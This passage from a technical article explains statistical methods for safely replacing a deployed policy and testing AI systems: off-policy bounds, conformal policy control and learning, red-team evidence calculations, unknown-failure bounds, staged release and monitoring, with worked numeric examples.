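The strictest version of the bound caps each weighted return at c. This can only lower the average, so the bound stays valid. Two penalties are then subtracted from the average, one for the variation between runs and one that grows with c. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, δ = 0.05 and m test runs, the second penalty is about 8.6c/(m − 1). For c = 10, it takes about 860 test runs to reduce this penalty to 0.1. If c had to be 3,325 to count the largest weights in full, it would take about 286,000 runs. In long tasks the method will therefore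 usually keep the old policy, even when the new one is better.

Thomas and colleagues also tried two less strict bounds, which rely on assumptions that are reasonable but not exactly true. On Mountain Car, a standard simulated task, the strict version found an improvement with 900 recorded runs, or with 400 when the search stayed closer to the old policy. When they repeated the procedure and collected new data with each approved policy, the least strict bound allowed improvements after as few as 50 runs. The permitted rate of wrongly approving a policy was 5%, but the methods did so in fewer than 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car and never in a small gridworld or in an advertising task based on a large company's data.

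That 5% applies to each round separately. Over ten rounds of improvement, the chance of approving at least one bad policy could reach 50%.

### Conformal policy control

A test of this kind can only accept or reject a candidate. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can allow part of the change. The method starts with a safe policy, an untested optimised policy, and a risk limit that the user chooses. Risk here means the average *loss*, for example the share of actions that break a constraint.

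1. For each action, take the smaller of two numbers: its probability under the optimised policy, and β times its probability under the safe policy. The number β is the cap.
2. Divide the results by their total so that they add up to 1.
3. Estimate the risk of the resulting policy from the safe policy's records.
4. Start with a low cap and raise it until the estimated risk reaches the user's limit.

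With three actions and a cap of 2, the first two steps look like this:

| Action | Safe policy | Optimised policy | Twice the safe probability | Smaller value | Capped policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.2 |

Action C ends up at four times its safe probability, not twice, because the smaller values add up to only 0.5 and dividing by that total doubles them. The cap therefore does not directly limit how much more likely an action can become. A low enough cap gives the safe policy, and a high enough one gives the optimised policy.

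The third step uses importance weighting, which gives each record a weight equal to its probability under the capped policy divided by its probability under the safe policy. As a precaution, the method then adds one imaginary record with the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight. The imaginary record makes a large difference when there are few real ones.

Suppose action A breaks the constraint 1% of the time, B 2% and C 20%, and the user's limit is 6%. If the records contain every action and violation in exactly the expected proportions, the estimates are:

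| Cap | Probabilities of A, B and C | True risk | Estimate from 100 records | Estimate from 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 2.2% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 3.4% | 5.3% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 0.25, 0.63, 0.13 | 4.0% | 6.3% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 5.4% | 9.0% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.17, 0.50, 0.33 | 7.8% | 13.6% | 8.4% |
| 12 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 12.7% | 22.1% | 13.7% |

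For a cap of 2, the largest weight is 4, so the estimate from 100 records is (5.4 + 4)/(100 + 4) = 9.0%. Of the caps in the table, the method would select 0.5 with 100 records and 2 with 1,000. More evidence allows a larger departure from the safe policy, as with pessimistic value estimates, but here the user sets a limit on risk and the method calculates how large the departure can be.

The search stops at the first cap that fails. A higher cap might still pass, since risk does not always rise with the cap, but choosing any cap that looks safe would favour those whose risk the records happen to understate.

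A language model has too many possible replies for a program to calculate the total in the second step, but it can follow the capped policy by *rejection sampling*. In the example, the program draws an action from the optimised policy. It always accepts A or B, accepts C with probability 1/6, and draws again after a rejection. This gives A, B and C probabilities of exactly 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and takes two draws on average. Users can change the limit without retraining either model.

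The ratio of the two policies' probabilities for a whole reply is again a product over many tokens, so long replies can easily reach the cap. The cap keeps the weights from becoming enormous, but it does so by limiting how much the model's long replies can change.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let α be the user's limit and B the largest possible loss. The theorem says that the average loss is at most

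α + max(α, B − α) × ε.

The *stability* term ε bounds the average proportional change in the chosen cap when one record replaces another. If a typical replacement moves the cap from 2.00 to 2.02, ε is about 0.01. With α = 0.06 and B = 1, the guaranteed risk is then 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.01, or 6.9%. The second term comes from using the same records to choose the cap and to justify it. Thomas and colleagues avoid this extra risk by setting aside test data, which leaves them fewer runs for finding a candidate.

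The theorem assumes that the safe policy stays within the limit, that losses are bounded, that both policies give some probability to the same actions, and that the weights are exact. Calculating exact weights over several rounds of improvement takes too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues treat all the past policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples. The experiments are evidence that this approximation works, but the theorem does not cover it.

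The two methods also provide different guarantees. Thomas and colleagues limit the chance of approving a policy that is too poor, while Prinster and colleagues limit the risk averaged over the datasets the method might have received. With a 6% limit on that average, a method could produce a policy with 10% risk from half of all datasets and one with 2% risk from the other half.

### Three experiments

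The first experiment tested a related method for setting thresholds and did not involve a capped policy. It used a language model's answers to medical questions, split into separate claims that each had a confidence score. The method set the minimum score a claim needed to stay in the answer. It kept the share of false claims at or below every target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives did.

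The second used the cap itself. A program chose which examples to learn from in three datasets, about robot arms, aircraft wings and health care. An artificial constraint put some examples off limits, and selecting uncertain examples led the program towards them. With the cap, violations stayed at the target of 20% while prediction errors fell, in some cases to below their level without the cap.

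The third used a small language model to propose sequences in a simulation of molecule design. Without control, more than 80% of the model's sequences were soon infeasible, meaning that they broke the rules of the simulated chemistry. The cap limited this share while the designs still improved. With limits somewhat above 60%, the results were slightly better than with no control, probably because the program wasted fewer evaluations.

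These results show that restraint can make a search more efficient. But in all three experiments, a violation led only to a wrong test answer or a wasted evaluation. A limit of 20% or 60% is sensible there but would be far too high for a car. Much lower limits require more records, because the imaginary record alone contributes 1/(n + 1) to the estimate for the safe policy. A limit of 0.1% therefore needs at least 999 records, even if none contains a violation.

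### Limiting harm to individuals

A policy can stay within a limit on total violations and still make some people worse off than the old policy would have. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) gives a method for deciding whom to treat that limits this kind of harm. It bounds the probability that a new person receives the treatment *and* has a worse outcome than they would have had without it. In the paper's example, an intervention benefits 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount, so a rule that maximises the average outcome would treat everyone.

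Because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment, the method uses a worst case. Only someone who would do badly with the treatment can be harmed by it, so the chance of harm is at most the chance of a bad outcome with treatment.

Suppose 199 people in a randomised trial received the treatment, and the limit is 2.5%. The simplest version treats a new person only if at most four of the 199 had both a bad outcome and a predicted chance of success at least as high as the new person's. The cutoff is four because (1 + 4)/(1 + 199) = 2.5%. Since the new person comes from the same population, the chance that they would do badly if treated and have one of the five highest predictions among those of the 200 who do badly is at most 5/200. This guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor, though the method will then treat fewer people. The full method also uses untreated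 people who did well, since treatment can only make someone worse off if they would have done well without it.

Jin and Egami applied it to an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory. They counted an outcome as good if the person's belief ended below 50 on the experiment's scale. These were the results for 667 people whose data had played no part in developing the rule:

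| Rule | People treated | Estimated harm | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Conformal policy learning | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |

The rule kept most of the benefit while reducing the estimated harm by more than a third. The harm estimate of 2.5% has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, so the test is too small to confirm that the limit held. However, the estimate is designed to err on the high side.

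The limit is also a percentage of everyone who might be treated, not just of those who are. If a rule treats only 5% of people, a limit of 2.5% allows it to harm half of those it treats.

Conformal policy control never compares outcomes for the same person, so it can use the safe policy's ordinary records. Conformal policy learning gives a guarantee closer to what most people mean by "do no harm", but its strongest form requires a randomised trial and outcomes that are either good or bad. Without a trial, a hidden confounder can invalidate the guarantee.

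### What these checks miss

The average risk can be low even when the risk at the hedged junctions is high. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is less informative about a particular action in a particular context. One solution, which Jin and Egami describe for their own method, is to calibrate separately within each group. This requires records that identify the group, but the commuter's camera does not show which hedges hide a driveway.

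The mix of situations may also change after the test. If the car moves to a district where three junctions in ten have hedges instead of one, the average risk of a policy that is dangerous only at hedges triples. Jin and Egami suggest giving more weight to records that resemble the new population, which works if the developers can measure the change. Reweighting cannot help with roadworks, because the records contain none.

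Actions that the old policy never took have no records either, and the effect depends on what the developers are estimating. When they estimate a return between 0 and 1, importance weighting in effect gives the missing actions a return of zero, so the estimate is too low and favours keeping the old policy. When they estimate harm, the same calculation counts the missing actions as harmless and makes the new policy look too safe. Conformal policy control rules out actions to which the safe policy gives a probability of exactly zero, but neural networks rarely give an action zero probability. An action with a probability of one in 10,000 under the safe policy may not appear in 1,000 records, and the capped policy could take it several times as often as the safe policy does. If the action is missing from the records, the imaginary record is the only allowance for its risk.

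### How little a clean test proves

Instead of relying on old records, developers can run the new policy under test conditions and count failures. Suppose they run 3,000 independent trials and see none. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of such a result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The trials therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the general formula. With no failures in n trials, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

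| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be almost |
|---|---|
| 29 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A fleet that passes a million junctions a day could have nearly 1,000 failures a day at the last of these rates. In the junction example, keeping speed leads to a collision once in 10,000 passes overall, so a random sample of 3,000 passes would have a 74% chance of containing no collision.

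Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change someone's mind. Suppose a system's rate of harmful replies is either 1% or 0.5%. If a test of 520 prompts produces no harmful replies, the odds in favor of the lower rate increase by a factor of about 14. If the possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result increases those odds by a factor of only 1.3. Clean tests can therefore provide strong evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

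Better-aimed tests are more efficient than larger ones. In one of Kaur's calculations, a team of testers would make an unsafe system fail 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One unsuccessful attempt by that team provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at the lower pair of rates. The testers' success rate helps distinguish unsafe systems from acceptable ones only if it differs between the two.

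Developers also have to decide when to stop looking for kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. The Good–Turing estimator estimates the chance that the next trial will reveal a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of trials. If 2,000 sessions with a coding agent reveal 12 kinds of failure, four of them only once, that chance is about 4/2,000, or 0.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an upper bound on the chance. The bound stays valid however often developers check it, so they can stop testing as soon as it is low enough. On records of real coding sessions, it was tighter than bounds based directly on the Good–Turing estimator.

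The method needs someone to recognise each failure and decide whether it is new, though an automated judge can do part of this work. It also assumes that the test tasks resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way. The result is a probability and does not indicate how bad the next new failure might be.

### Testing in stages

No single test covers unfamiliar states, but developers can run several in sequence, exposing the policy to more of the real world only after it passes a safer test.

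The first stage uses *held-out conditions*. Developers should leave a whole kind of situation out of training, such as every recording with a temporary traffic light, and then see whether the model stops, asks or drives on. If they pick test recordings at random, nearly identical commutes end up in both training and testing, and the model can pass by remembering what it saw in training. A thousand runs past the same roadworks are weak evidence of how the model will handle other roadworks, so the number of different layouts matters more than the number of runs. Once developers have adjusted the model in response to the results, they need a new condition to test it on, for the same reason that Thomas and colleagues use their test data for only one candidate.

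The second stage simulates rare events. Suppose a cyclist comes out from behind the hedge once in 1,000 passes. Only about three of 3,000 passes on the road would include a cyclist, but a simulator can put one in every pass. If the car avoids the cyclist in all 3,000 simulated passes, its chance of hitting a cyclist who appears is below about 0.1%, and its chance of a collision on an ordinary pass is below about one in a million. The one-in-a-million figure depends on the simulated cyclists behaving like real ones and on the estimate of how often cyclists appear. It also covers only dangers that someone thought to simulate.

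Simulators are imperfect, so the third stage compares the new policy with the baseline on real hardware. Robot studies often use only 10 to 60 trials per policy, according to Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*. Their method lets testers check the result after every trial without increasing the chance of a false conclusion. A simplified version starts with a score of 1. After each pair of trials, it multiplies the score by

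1 + 0.5 × (new policy's result − baseline's result),

where results lie between 0 and 1. If only the new policy succeeds, the score rises by half, and if only the baseline succeeds, it halves. If the new policy is no better than the baseline, the score does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. The testers can therefore declare an improvement at 20, with at most a 5% risk of being wrong.

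Eight wins in a row are enough to conclude that the new policy is better. If the baseline succeeds 60% of the time and the new policy 80%, reaching that conclusion takes about 65 pairs of trials on average, which is more than many robot studies run. The full method adjusts the multiplier as results come in. It also gives credit for partial success, so a robot that completes 90% of a task scores better than one that never moves. In tests on existing robot data, the full method needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard methods with a fixed number of trials.

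With several candidates, testers also have to decide which pair to compare next, and ten policies give 45 pairs. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations or expert opinion to decide which comparisons to settle first, but bases the ranking only on real trials. A poor simulator therefore wastes time, but the chance of a wrong ranking stays within the limit the testers set. Both methods compare average performance, so a policy can win while being worse at something the trials didn't cover.

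The fourth stage is a limited release. Suppose the fleet passes a million junctions a day, and the new policy causes a collision once in 10,000 passes. A full release would cause about 100 collisions on the first day. A release to 1% of the cars would cause about one a day, with a 95% chance of at least one within three days. The limited release would reveal the fault almost as soon and do a hundredth of the daily harm, but finding the fault would still take a real collision. A limited release is therefore a good way to find faults that people can put right, but it is a poor substitute for the earlier stages when a fault can't be put right.

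A trial can also end too soon. If the bank's system responds slowly on three nights a year, at random, a 30-day trial of the faster payroll program has a 77% chance of missing all three. Simulating a slow response takes minutes and directly tests how the program handles one.

The last stage, monitoring, continues for as long as the policy is in use. Prinster and colleagues point to statistical methods that detect when situations begin to differ from those in the calibration records. Developers can also watch for events that are more common than the harm. If there are 100 near misses for every collision, tracking near misses will usually reveal a problem much sooner. Developers should decide in advance what will trigger a return to the old policy, because after a problem appears there will be pressure to explain it away.

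The developers should keep the old policy running or ready to run, and practise switching back to it, so that they can do so quickly. Switching back limits the harm from a failure but does not make the first failure less likely. *R-BED* makes this distinction about containment in general and recommends measuring each safeguard by running the same tests with it on and off. Restoring the payroll program's two-second delay is quick, but it does not recover money that has already been paid twice. During the trial, the company could hold each night's payments until a second program has checked them for duplicates.
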